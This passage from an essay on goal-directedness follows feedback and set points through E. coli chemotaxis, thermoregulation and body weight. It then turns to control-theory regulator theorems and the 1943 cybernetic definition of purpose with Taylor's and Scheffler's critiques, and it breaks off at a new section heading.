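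In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) then proved that the Barkai-Leibler model has integral feedback built into its structure. They also argued that any system needs some form of integral feedback to adapt exactly without finely tuned parameters. In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, Xiao and Doyle describe a more general version as well known: for a large class of systems, a system adapts exactly and robustly if and only if it has integral feedback.

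Real cells only approximate this. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, measured CheA's activity and found that it recovered less completely as the concentration of attractant rose. The likely reason is that each receptor has only a few methylation sites. As they fill up, CheR can no longer add methyl groups at the constant rate the model assumes. Adaptation was more precise for aspartate and MeAsp than for most other attractants. In *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network*, activity after adaptation averaged 79 percent of its earlier level but varied widely from cell to cell.

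This imprecision may not matter much for climbing a gradient. In simulations by Neumann and colleagues, cells that recovered only about 60 percent of their activity drifted up almost as fast as cells that adapted exactly, but gathered less tightly around the peak. Adaptation was especially poor for serine and cysteine, which slow the growth of *E. coli* at high concentrations. Neumann and colleagues speculate that natural selection favored the imprecision because it keeps cells away from harmful amounts.

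### A set point without a stored target

In a room thermostat, a dial holds the target temperature. Turning the dial doesn't change how fast the boiler heats the room, and an engineer who takes the thermostat apart can point to the part that holds the setting.

In *E. coli*, the activity to which the receptors return depends on the amounts and speeds of CheR and CheB, the same enzymes that correct the error, so no separate part corresponds to a thermostat's dial. Alon's group found that more CheR raises the set point but also makes the cell adapt faster. The cell adds methyl groups at one rate and removes them at another, and the difference between the rates is proportional to the error. Barkai and Leibler write that the system continuously compares its activity with a reference value, which describes the equation well, although no molecule in the cell holds that value and no separate step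 performs the subtraction.

The methyl groups store the accumulated error, not the set point. A stored set point would be the same in a cell that has adapted to a high concentration and one that has adapted to a low concentration, since both have returned to the same activity, but the first cell carries more methyl groups. A sentence in *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) can be read as saying that the methyl groups store the set point.

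The set point is still a fact about the cell. Biologists can use it to predict the level to which activity will return after an untested stimulus, and they can move it by changing the amount of CheR. The claim that a cell has a particular set point can therefore be tested and found false, even though no part of the cell represents the value. If goals are like set points in this respect, failing to find a stored goal inside an organism does not show that the organism has no goal.

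### Body temperature

Physiologists have had a similar argument about how the human body controls its temperature. Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, argued that the body has several largely independent control loops, one for each kind of response. Each loop has its own combination of sensors in the skin and deeper in the body, and its own nerve pathways to the organ it controls. He rejected nearly all of the older view, in which the brain averages signals from temperature sensors all over the body, compares the average with a reference value, and signals the blood vessels, sweat glands and muscles to respond. Nobody has found the network that was supposed to calculate the average and coordinate the responses.

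His main evidence is that the temperatures at which different responses begin can shift separately. In rats with shock caused by a bacterial toxin, the brain temperature below which the animal starts producing extra heat falls by about 2 °C, while the temperature at which blood vessels in the tail widen to release heat falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all. If both responses depended on one reference value, the two thresholds should move together.

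Critics replied that another system may have taken over one of the responses. A rat in shock has to keep its blood vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so it can't widen them to lose heat. Romanovsky accepted that there may be a good reason for the unusual response but thought this irrelevant, since the thresholds still moved independently. His reply is strong against a single controller that always determines every response, but weaker against one that other systems can sometimes override.

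Independent loops can hold a steady temperature because they act on the same body. Suppose one loop causes sweating above 37.3 °C and another causes shivering below 36.5 °C. Sweating cools the body toward 37.3 °C and stops there, before shivering would start, so the two responses rarely occur together. The temperature stays mostly between the thresholds, although neither loop contains the number 37 or receives a signal from the other.

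Fever can be explained without a stored reference value, although it seems to favor the older view. A person with a body temperature of 38 °C may shiver at the start of a fever but sweats after a long run. Physiologists usually explain the difference by saying that fever raises the set point. This is useful because it distinguishes a body that is warming itself from one that is failing to stay cool. But if the illness raises the thresholds for both shivering and sweating, that is enough to make the body defend a higher temperature.

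Romanovsky found three current uses of "set point" in his field. Some physiologists mean a reference signal inside a unified controller, which he thought does not exist. Others mean the threshold of a single loop, which is accurate but confusing when the same term also describes the whole body. Many simply mean the temperature at which the body is regulated. He accepted the facts behind this last use, but he thought researchers would keep looking for a comparator in the brain because of the term, and he proposed replacing it with "balance point".

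His view has since gained support. A handbook chapter, *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018), presents the federation of independent loops as the consensus, but Cheung's *Thermoregulatory control remains controversial* lists three competing models, in one of which the body regulates its heat content rather than its temperature. Most experts agree that the body responds to heat and cold mainly through negative feedback, but they disagree about how many controllers there are and what exactly they control.

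### Body weight

Researchers disagree about how much the body regulates its weight. According to the set-point model, the body has a target level of fat and adjusts appetite and energy use to return to it. According to the settling-point model, weight simply settles where energy intake matches energy use.

Suppose someone starts eating 250 more kilocalories a day, and each extra kilogram of body weight uses about 25 kilocalories a day. The person gains about 10 kilograms, at which point the extra weight uses up the extra energy. Their weight is then stable, although no part of the body has measured it or compared it with anything. Similarly, after a lasting increase in rainfall, a lake rises until water flows out as fast as it flows in.

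A third model, the "dual intervention point" model, combines the two. Weight drifts with circumstances between a lower and an upper limit, and the body resists strongly only outside them. The biologist John Speakman and colleagues compared these models in 2011. A later review, *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, found that there was still no consensus. It also noted that the models come from animal data, and that biological control is unlikely to be visible in affluent societies, where food and culture affect weight so much.

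Regaining weight after a diet fits both the set-point and settling-point models, though it is often taken as evidence for a set point. In the settling-point model, a dieter who goes back to eating as before regains the weight because intake and use balance at the old weight. The models differ on the effect of a lasting change, such as a permanent supply of richer food. Weight would settle at a new level in the settling-point model, as calcium does in the cow with proportional feedback, but not if the body firmly defended a set point.

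On that test, the worldwide rise in obesity counts against a fixed set point, as Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014) point out in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*. They add that a set point for weight has remained elusive and has given little practical help to people trying to lose weight. But set points need not be fixed. *Fatness and fitness*, which models the evolution of fat storage, predicts that animals have a critical level of reserves below which they try to gain more, and that this level changes with the season and the food supply. Defenders of the set point can therefore say that modern conditions have raised it. That reply is weak without evidence of the new set point other than the new weight, such as evidence that people resist being moved away from it in either direction.

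A set point can itself be a balance of opposing processes, although the names of the two models suggest that these are different things. Receptor activity in *E. coli* has a set point because two opposing processes balance at that level. Extra attractant disturbs the receptors without changing *r* or *b*, so the balance stays where it was. The lake's level is also a balance, but extra rain changes one of the two flows that determine where the balance lies. A level is a set point in the strong sense if it does not depend on the disturbance, and researchers can test this without looking inside the system for a target.

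### Whether a regulator must contain a model

Some theorems in control theory seem to require an internal representation after all. The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established in the 1970s, concerns regulators that completely cancel some class of disturbances. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarizes it, such a regulator must, under suitable conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

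The theorem proves less than the word "copy" suggests. A constant disturbance comes from a process in which nothing changes, so anything that keeps its value until an error pushes it is a copy of that process. Methylation in *E. coli* is an example, because when activity is at the set point, methylation stays at whatever level it has reached. The "internal model" of a constant disturbance is therefore just the integral feedback already described. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular cycle, a regulator would need an internal oscillation with the same period.

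Francis and Wonham assumed that regulation is perfect and stays perfect when the system's parameters change. In 2003 the mathematician Eduardo Sontag proved a version of their result better suited to cells. It doesn't require this robustness or a clear division between the controller and what it controls, but it assumes instead that the system can detect the signals it adapts to. Both versions concern exact adaptation, so neither applies strictly to a cell that recovers 79 percent of its activity.

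The model can also be hard to recognize in the mechanism. *Systems Biology* describes a circuit in which a signal increases a molecule X, and X increases both Y and the output Z, while Y speeds up the removal of Z. When the signal doubles, X and Y both eventually double. The cell then makes and removes Z twice as fast, so Z returns to its old level. Yet Z affects neither X nor Y, so no loop runs from the output back to the input. Unlike a circuit with ordinary feedback, this one would not respond if another enzyme began to destroy Z, and the level of Z would stay low.

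A bacterium also meets disturbances that its one integrator cannot cancel, and it relies on this to climb gradients. As a cell swims steadily up a gradient, the attractant keeps increasing, so methylation must too. If methylation has to increase at a steady rate *s*, the equation for *m* gives an activity of (*r* − *s*)/*b*, which is below the set point, so the cell tumbles less for as long as it keeps going up. A cell with a second integrator could cancel this error too, but it would then tumble at its usual rate while swimming up the gradient and lose the longer runs that make it climb. The set point of the receptors is therefore not the goal of chemotaxis, and a cell that always held its activity at the set point could not reach that goal.

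Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a broader claim in 1970, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem behind this slogan, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, is narrower. It covers regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that the outcomes have the lowest entropy (a measure of uncertainty). The simplest of these regulators must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, which means roughly that the system's state alone determines the regulator's action. The original version assumes that the regulator knows that state perfectly.

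A list that pairs cold weather with a heater and hot weather with a fan would be a model in this sense. It does not have to predict the weather or resemble it in any other way. A "good" regulator may also not be good for the organism, because keeping a body at a constant lethal temperature still makes its temperature perfectly predictable.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reworked the result for systems that sense only part of their surroundings. They proved that whenever a system can perform a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives new input. The theorem depends on the observer, because the model is an interpretation that the observer imposes on the system. That model may be trivial, which is how they account for simple artificial creatures that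 perform tasks with no apparent model. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) makes a similar link for the older internal model principle. If a self-contained system has an internal model in the engineers' sense, an observer can also describe it as estimating something from evidence. *The Algorithmic Regulator* instead treats both the regulator and its world as deterministic computer programs.

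An observer could fairly easily describe *E. coli* in this way. The methylation of the receptors tracks the background concentration of attractant, so the observer may call it the cell's estimate of that concentration, which the cell revises as attractant binds. But the estimate concerns the cell's surroundings and does not specify the activity level to which the receptors return, let alone the peak of the gradient. The theorems are about models of what a regulator has to deal with, so even where their assumptions hold, they give no reason to think that the goal is represented inside the regulator.

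## The 1943 definition of purpose and Taylor's critique

An observer can describe almost any successful regulator as having a model of its surroundings, but that description doesn't determine which state, if any, is the regulator's goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to settle this question for animals and machines from their behavior alone. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist who had worked with Walter Cannon at Harvard, Norbert Wiener was a mathematician and Julian Bigelow was an engineer.

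The 1943 paper grew out of war work. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as behavior that reduces the gap between the present state and an intended one. The seven-page paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, estimates that the paper is now the most cited modern work on teleology.

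Nahas traces the central idea of the 1943 definition to earlier American philosophers and psychologists who treated purpose as a feature of behavior, including Ralph Barton Perry, whose Harvard seminars Wiener attended. Perry discussed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

### Behavior seen from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished two ways of studying an object. The "behavioristic" method compares the object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) with its input (any outside event that changes it), without examining what is inside. The "functional" method examines the object's internal structure. "Functional" here does not refer to what a part is for. Berg and Brown's tracks of swimming *E. coli* are behavioristic data, while knowledge of the chain from receptor to CheY to motor comes from functional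 study.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purpose by the behavioristic method, which examines what an object does rather than how it is built. A cat and a torpedo have little in common internally, since a cat consists largely of protein and water and a torpedo of metal, but both may close in on a moving target. If purpose is a pattern in behavior, finding the mechanism that produces the pattern cannot show that the purpose was an illusion. However, purpose in this sense may not explain the pattern either, because the purpose and the pattern are the same thing.

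Their classification divides behavior in two, then divides one of the halves, and so on.

| Division | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Does the object supply the energy for its output? | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Purposeful or random | May an observer interpret the behavior as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: carrying a glass to the mouth. Random: a roulette wheel |
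| With or without feedback | Do signals from the goal change the behavior while it is under way? | With: a target-seeking torpedo. Without: a striking snake |
| Predictive or not | Does the object extrapolate the path of a moving goal? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse. Not: an amoeba |
| Order of prediction | How many paths does the object have to foresee? | One: the cat. Two: a person throwing a stone at a moving target |

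They added that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because the strength of a smell indicates distance but not time. They also suggested that humans can make quite high-order predictions, while other mammals may be limited to low-order ones.

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to such a condition. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague and leaves the definition with little operational meaning. They kept the concept of purpose because of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth, but not which muscles contract or in what order. They called this a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation. Their case for an external definition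 therefore starts from something people know about themselves without watching their own behavior.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow rejected the common view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is useful because it favors no outcome. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement has no final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how it works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because signals from the target steer it. The paper called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

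"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "teleological" to mean purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback, in which the object's margin of error relative to its goal determines what it does next. The paper inconsistently states that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, but also sets apart a class of purposeful behavior that has none. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog so fast that no nerve impulse could travel from its eye to its muscles in time to alter the strike.

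Nahas suggests that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "feedback" in two senses. In the first, a signal from the goal starts the behavior, which all purposeful behavior requires. In the second, the behavior keeps adjusting to such signals, which only teleological behavior does. This reading makes the classification consistent, but it counts a signal as feedback even when it corrects nothing. The snake has information about the frog before it strikes, but the result of the strike cannot change the strike. It seems better to say that purposeful behavior needs information about the goal at some point, and that feedback is one way of using it. On that view, feedback is not what makes behavior purposeful, and the snake's strike counts as purposeful only under the definition's vague clause about interpretation.

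### Feedback that overshoots

Feedback can also make behavior worse. Suppose a hand is 8 millimeters to the right of where it should be, and each correction moves it back by some multiple of the error. If the multiple is 0.5, the errors run 8, 4, 2, 1, and the hand settles. If it is 1.5, they run 8, −4, 2, −1, so the hand swings from side to side but still settles. If it is 2.5, they run 8, −12, 18, −27, and each correction leaves the hand further off.

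A delayed correction can do the same harm as one that is too strong. If a push to the left arrives half a swing late, the hand is already on its way left, and the push drives it further. At that frequency, the feedback has turned from negative to positive.

Wiener and Bigelow knew this behavior from machines. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener says they asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes a patient overshoot during a voluntary act, such as picking up a pencil, and then swing out of control. Rosenblueth replied at once that purpose tremor does this, and that it often goes with injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

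Rosenblueth and colleagues inferred from this resemblance that the main job of the cerebellum might be to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They offered this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it was thin, since different faults can produce similar swings. It is still a good example of their approach. They described a movement by its goal and noticed that the errors grew as the goal came closer, which suggested which part of the mechanism to examine and what it might be doing. A record of muscle contractions without the goal would have included the same swings, but it would not have shown that they were failed corrections.

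The emphasis on purpose did not last. *The Things We Do*, a book on purposeful behavior, points out that purpose hardly figures in Wiener's *Cybernetics* apart from the term "purpose tremor". Nahas suggests that "information" replaced "purpose" as the word that linked machines and organisms.

### Purpose without causes

Feedback seems to remove the worry about later events causing earlier ones. The torpedo turns because of sound that has already reached it, and its turn affects the sound that reaches it next. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, credits the 1943 paper with this solution, in which present causes have present effects but act in a circle.

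Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that purposefulness as they defined it is "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and that a study of purpose is useful if it avoids problems of causality. Nahas considers three readings of this remark. It may be a clumsy reference to circular causation, but their definition of purpose also covers cases without feedback, where causation is not circular. It may mean that purpose only describes behavior and does not explain it. Or it may mean that causes belong to the study of the inside of an object and purposes to the study of its behavior, so that treating a purpose as a cause, backward or forward, confuses the two. Nahas thinks this last reading is the most likely, because the paper's final sentence contrasts behavior with "functional relationships".

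On either of the last two readings, the paper claims less than its reputation suggests. "The torpedo turns in order to reach the ship" would describe how the torpedo's turns are related to the ship's position, but not what produced them. Rosenblueth and colleagues said that the concept of purpose is necessary for understanding some kinds of behavior, but they did not say what it would help a person who already knew the causes to understand.

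### Whether everything behaves

The American philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the 1943 paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), after Wiener's book had made cybernetics famous. (Charles Taylor, whose formula for goal-directed behavior dates from 1964, is a different philosopher.) Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume of *Philosophy of Science*, and Taylor wrote a rejoinder. Walter Buckley's anthology *Systems Research for Behavioral Science* later reprinted the 1943 paper and Taylor's critique side by side.

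One premise Taylor criticized was that behavior is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. On that definition, he noted, a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move, so a boulder in a river would be behaving.

The 1943 paper contains a partial answer. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow agreed that the term "behavior" was too broad to be useful by itself, and they narrowed it with adjectives. The boulder supplies no energy, so its behavior is passive, and in their classification only active behavior can be purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener defended the definitions in their reply and complained that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything they had written. In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that they had cleared up some of the difficulties but said the fundamental ones remained.

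A broad definition of behavior causes no problem as long as a later step excludes the boulder. Only the requirement that the object supply its own energy excludes it, and Rosenblueth and Wiener weakened that requirement in the same reply.

### Whether any end state can be a goal

Taylor had a better case against the premise that a goal is a final condition of "definite correlation" with something else. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the word "correlation" only once and never defined it. Taylor pointed out that in ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. Anything that comes to rest stands in some relationship to the things around it, so almost any outcome would qualify as a goal.

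The Hungarian philosopher Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (a study of the "internal goal" in cybernetics), describes a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands end in a definite position at a definite time, yet nobody thinks the clock was running in order to get there. Rózsahegyi argues that this is because the end state is irrelevant to understanding how the clock ran beforehand. That seems right, but the 1943 definition does not require a goal to be relevant in this way.

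Taylor's example was a torpedo that a ship pulls in by a wire fastened to the torpedo's nose. It ends up in the same relation to the ship as a torpedo that steers by sound. It also corrects for disturbances, since the wire keeps pulling it toward the ship after a wave pushes it aside. Taylor argued that if the sound-guided torpedo has a purpose, the torpedo on the wire should have one too.

The 1943 scheme allowed an easy answer to this. The ship supplies the energy that moves the torpedo, so the torpedo's behavior is passive and cannot be purposeful. But Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up that answer in their reply. As Nahas notes, they now allowed passive behavior to be purposeful and gave the magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. The change did remove one inconsistency. The croupier's hand supplies the energy for a roulette wheel, so under the 1943 scheme the wheel is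 passive, and the question of whether it has a purpose should not have arisen.

Counting a compass needle as purposeful makes it much harder to exclude Taylor's towed torpedo. The earth's magnetic field turns the needle toward north, much as the wire draws the torpedo toward the ship. Rosenblueth and Wiener could still have reserved the word "teleological" for active objects controlled by feedback, which would exclude both the needle and the torpedo. But they had widened their definition of purpose in general, which Taylor had already criticized as too wide. In his rejoinder, he still held that one could plausibly pick any state that actually results as the goal, and he cited a 1935 argument for this by the philosopher C. A. Mace.

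This objection succeeds against the definition as it stands, but it does not show that all end states are equally good candidates for goals. A compass needle pushed to the east swings back, whereas the hands of the stopped clock stay at three if someone moves them there. The 1943 definition mentions only where the behavior ends, so it leaves out this difference, which anyone can observe from outside.

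Taylor also questioned whether a system can be said to reach a final condition at all. Homeostasis supports his doubt. A healthy body stays near 37 °C for decades, and the sweating and shivering that keep it there never finish. The word "final" fits a torpedo, which explodes on arrival, far better than it fits a thermostat, which keeps regulating the temperature.

### Whose goal a machine has

Rosenblueth and colleagues had called the torpedo purposeful in itself. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo passes through many positions and ends up in a definite relation to many things, including the seabed below it and the port it came from. On Taylor's view, people single out the ship as its goal because they know what the navy wanted.

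Rosenblueth and Wiener answered with the example of a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if suitable mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a human driver, were guiding the car. According to Rózsahegyi, they held that a sound-guided torpedo's goal is the source of the sound, a light-seeking machine's goal is the light, and a mechanical dog's goal is the rabbit it chases. They considered the designer's purposes irrelevant.

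On how to identify a goal, Rosenblueth and Wiener had a stronger argument than Taylor. If a torpedo hits a noisemaker towed some distance behind a ship, it was following the sound, whatever the navy wanted it to do. We can learn this without asking the designer.

A toilet tank illustrates the same point. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains that most tanks have a line inside marking the best water level for flushing, and that a float closes the valve when the water is high enough. If the float is badly adjusted, the tank refills to some other level after every flush. The manufacturer intended the level at the line, but the float determines the level the tank actually restores, and a person can measure that level without having noticed the line.

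Human purposes do explain why a machine has a particular goal. When a driver presses the "set" button of a cruise control at 65 miles per hour, that speed becomes the one the system maintains, and a sensible explanation of this would mention the driver. But once she has pressed the button, the car will hold 65 on hills whether or not she still wants to go that fast. Taylor's objection therefore seems to confuse how a machine got its goal with how anyone can tell what the goal is. Rózsahegyi agrees with him about the origin of the goal. She argues that a machine's internal structure specifies the end state in advance only because someone built it to, so the goal makes sense only as part of human activity. That conclusion cannot apply directly to a bacterium, because nobody built it.

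Rosenblueth and Wiener had complained that Taylor criticized their account of purpose without offering one of his own. In his rejoinder, Taylor admitted this but denied that it weakened his criticisms. He proposed, crediting a 1926 paper by C. J. Ducasse, that behavior is purposeful when whoever performs it desires some end and believes the behavior will help bring it about. The driver of the car meets this condition, but the mechanical controls do not.

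The driver and the controls may also behave differently. If the man steps into a shop, the driver can wait outside for him, while a machine that steers by the sight of him loses the signal it needs. But Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this as a fact about behavior. It gives no reason to think that belief and desire are anything more than a wider range of responses.

A stronger point for Taylor is that people do not usually discover their own purposes by observation. He remarked that an agent does not need to watch his own behavior to infer what he is after. The 1943 paper supports this point, since it bases the concept of purpose on the awareness of voluntary activity. For human action, then, its external definition leaves out something the paper itself relies on.

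Requiring belief and desire is too strict a condition for all goals, though. Plankton sink when the light grows stronger and a body sweats when it overheats, and physiologists describe the goals of both without assuming that any belief is involved. Taylor used "belief" broadly. He said that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. But the broader the notion of belief becomes, the harder it is to deny that a torpedo has beliefs. By the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, an observer can attribute beliefs to any successful regulator. If "belief" means only that, Taylor's condition no longer distinguishes the driver from the machine. If it means more, his condition accounts for the purposes of humans and perhaps some animals, but not for the goals physiologists describe.

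Hans Jonas and other European philosophers later made a different complaint, that cybernetics had no place for the individual whose goal it is.

### Goals that are missing, and goals that compete

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two more problems. The first, as Rózsahegyi reports it, is that Rosenblueth and colleagues defined the goal as a final condition but also wrote that signals from the goal guide behavior on the way there. A final condition cannot send those signals because it does not exist yet. Their source must exist throughout, so the goal must be an object, such as the ship or the rabbit. The examples in Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply are all objects or sources, which fits this conclusion.

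But some behavior has a goal even when the object sought does not exist. A salmon whose home stream has dried up gets no signals from it, and people look for treasure that nobody buried. Similarly, Macnab and Koshland's bacteria swam smoothly after a sudden rise in serine, as if climbing a gradient, although there was none.

Treating the goal as an object also fails when the object exists. Rosenblueth and Wiener observed that one light-sensitive machine may seek light and another avoid it. Both machines respond to the same lamp, so the lamp cannot be the whole goal. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal must be a relation between the machine and the object, such as being near the lamp or far from it. This matches the wording of the 1943 definition and again makes the goal a future condition.

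Dropping the requirement that the signals come from the goal avoids this problem. Light from the lamp guides the machine, and its goal is to be near the lamp, which is where such guidance usually leads. On this account, Macnab and Koshland's cells were responding to a change that, outside the laboratory, usually means that a cell is swimming toward more serine. Their behavior can have the goal of reaching more serine even when they have no chance of reaching it. Because the account depends on what usually happens, an observer cannot identify the goal from a single piece of behavior alone.

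Scheffler's other problem is how to choose the goal when several objects fit the definition. A frog that snaps up a fly also snaps up something small, dark and moving, and the 1943 definition gives no reason to call one the goal rather than the other. Part of the answer is to separate them, as the noisemaker separates the ship from the sound. Frogs will snap at small dark pellets moved past them, which suggests that their snapping is directed at small moving things, and that catching flies is the benefit that explains why they snap. MeAsp separates attractant from food for *E. coli* in the same way.

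Such experiments eliminate candidates but may never leave exactly one. If two descriptions apply to all the same cases, no test can distinguish them. "Near the sound source" and "where the sound is loudest" refer to different places only when an echo or an obstacle makes the sound loudest away from its source. An experimenter can always look for another such case, so the difficulty is no worse than that of describing what any instrument responds to. Still, it means that a goal attribution may be somewhat indefinite even when it is true.

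### What counts as feedback

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that critics such as Taylor and Scheffler had mostly attacked the "black box" approach and the choice of the word "teleological". He noted that both the critics and their opponents had accepted the concept of feedback itself more or less on intuition.

Defining purpose by feedback is circular. Rosenblueth and colleagues explained feedback as control by the margin of error relative to a goal, so an observer would have to know the goal before recognizing the feedback and could not use the feedback to identify the goal. Taylor restated their definition without the word "goal", saying that the effects of an object's behavior act back on the object indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing. But this comes close to including a ball in flight, which pushes air aside and slows down because the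 air pushes back, and few people would call air resistance a control system.

It is also doubtful whether the behavioristic method can detect feedback. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found a way to make amplifiers for undersea telephone cables that would keep working as their vacuum tubes aged. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes how he built in far more amplification than he needed and then used negative feedback to remove most of it.

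If an amplifier multiplies its input by *G*, and a fraction *f* of the output is subtracted from the input, then the overall amplification is

*G* / (1 + *Gf*)

With *G* at 100 and *f* at 0.09, the result is 10. A plain amplifier that multiplies by 10 and has no feedback gives the same output for the same steady input, so someone who compares only inputs with outputs cannot tell the two apart. If the tubes lose half their strength, the plain amplifier's multiplier drops from 10 to 5, while that of the amplifier with feedback drops only to about 9.1. This difference appears only when something inside the amplifier changes, and the behavioristic method leaves the amplifier's internal workings out of consideration.

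Feedback that passes through the surroundings is easier to detect from outside. An observer can move the target while the torpedo is on its way, or muffle the sound, and see whether the torpedo changes course. A snake mid-strike would fail this test, but Taylor's towed torpedo would pass, since it turns when the ship turns and drifts when someone cuts the wire. To exclude it, the observer has to find out where the energy comes from. The sound-guided torpedo has an engine with its own fuel, which a faint sound controls, whereas the wire that guides the towed torpedo also pulls it. The requirement that Rosenblueth and Wiener relaxed in 1950 was therefore more important than they seem to have noticed.

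### The two loops in *E. coli*

Rosenblueth and colleagues mentioned single-celled organisms only briefly. They thought an amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, and classed such reactions as feedback without prediction. *E. coli* looks like another example, and biologists now know enough about it to check whether the definition fits.

The most obvious feedback in a swimming *E. coli* is the return of receptor activity to its set point through methylation, which matches the 1943 description of feedback almost perfectly. If the goal is whatever state the feedback restores, the cell's goal is a certain level of receptor activity. But the 1943 definition also requires a goal to be a correlation with another object or event, and this one does not qualify because the receptors are part of the cell. A behavioristic study also could not have found this feedback without fluorescent labels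 or some other way to look inside the cell.

Another loop runs through the water. The cell's swimming changes the concentration it meets, which affects when it tumbles and so where it swims next.

Two experiments show that climbing depends on this outer loop rather than the inner one. Mattingly and colleagues fixed cells in place, so nothing the cells did could change the concentration they met. This cut the outer loop but left the inner one working normally, and the cells adapted without climbing. The strain that evolved without CheR, an enzyme essential to the inner loop, still climbed.

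Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, would probably have distrusted this preference for the outer loop. He held that purposive systems control their own input, and he counted the failure to describe control from the behaving system's point of view among the blunders of early cybernetic psychology. An *E. coli* cell senses how much attractant its receptors bind, not its distance from a concentration peak. Powers's approach is a sound way to find out what a system senses and corrects. In *E. coli*, however, the quantity the cell corrects internally differs from the end to which its swimming leads, so finding the one does not identify the other.

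The outer loop fits the 1943 definition only loosely. Under that definition, the remaining distance to the goal should control the behavior. Suppose the attractant increases by 1 percent with every 21 micrometers toward the peak. A cell swimming straight toward the peak at 21 micrometers per second then encounters a rise of 1 percent per second, whether it is 1 millimeter or 5 millimeters away. As long as both places are within the range where the cell responds to proportional changes, its runs lengthen by the same amount in each, even though the error is five times as large at 5 millimeters.

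In the 1943 account, a bloodhound can judge distance by the strength of a smell. In a bacterium, adaptation largely removes the effect of the absolute concentration on tumbling, which depends instead on whether the concentration has been rising or falling. The cell therefore responds to whether the error is shrinking or growing, not to its size.

It is unclear whether the loop counts as negative feedback while the cell is climbing, because a rise in attractant makes the cell less likely to tumble and so prolongs the movement that caused the rise. The effect opposes the movement only when the cell heads down the gradient. Near a peak, the two responses together act as a correction. A cell that swims past the peak meets a falling concentration, tumbles sooner than it otherwise would, and sets off in a new direction that may take it back. On average, cells that leave the peak return to it without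 measuring their distance from it.

Taylor's worry about human purposes has little force here, because the evidence for the cell's goal comes from changing the chemicals and watching where the cells go. His complaint about "correlation" matters more. A cell that dies and sinks also ends in a definite relation to the bottom of the dish, and the 1943 definition cannot explain why the peak is its goal and the bottom is not. The explanation has to mention that swimming cells return to the peak after being carried away and reach it from many starting points.

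## Persistence and plasticity as tests of goal-directedness

Philosophers use "persistence" for the tendency to return toward a goal after a disturbance, and "plasticity" for the capacity to reach the same goal from different places or by different routes. From 1950 on, several writers used such features, rather than feedback, to say what goal-directedness is.

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), defined adaptation partly by what a system would do if its circumstances were different. R. B. Braithwaite (1953) made plasticity the mark of goal-directed behavior. Ernest Nagel combined persistence and plasticity in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and revised his account in two lectures in 1977. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, follows Nagel in calling such accounts "system-property" theories. These theories treat goal-directedness as something a system has because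 of its present organization, whatever its history, so a thermostat that came together by accident could still have a goal.

Unlike the 1943 definition, persistence and plasticity concern how a system reaches its end state when circumstances vary, so they exclude the clock that stopped at eleven.

### Variables that compensate for one another

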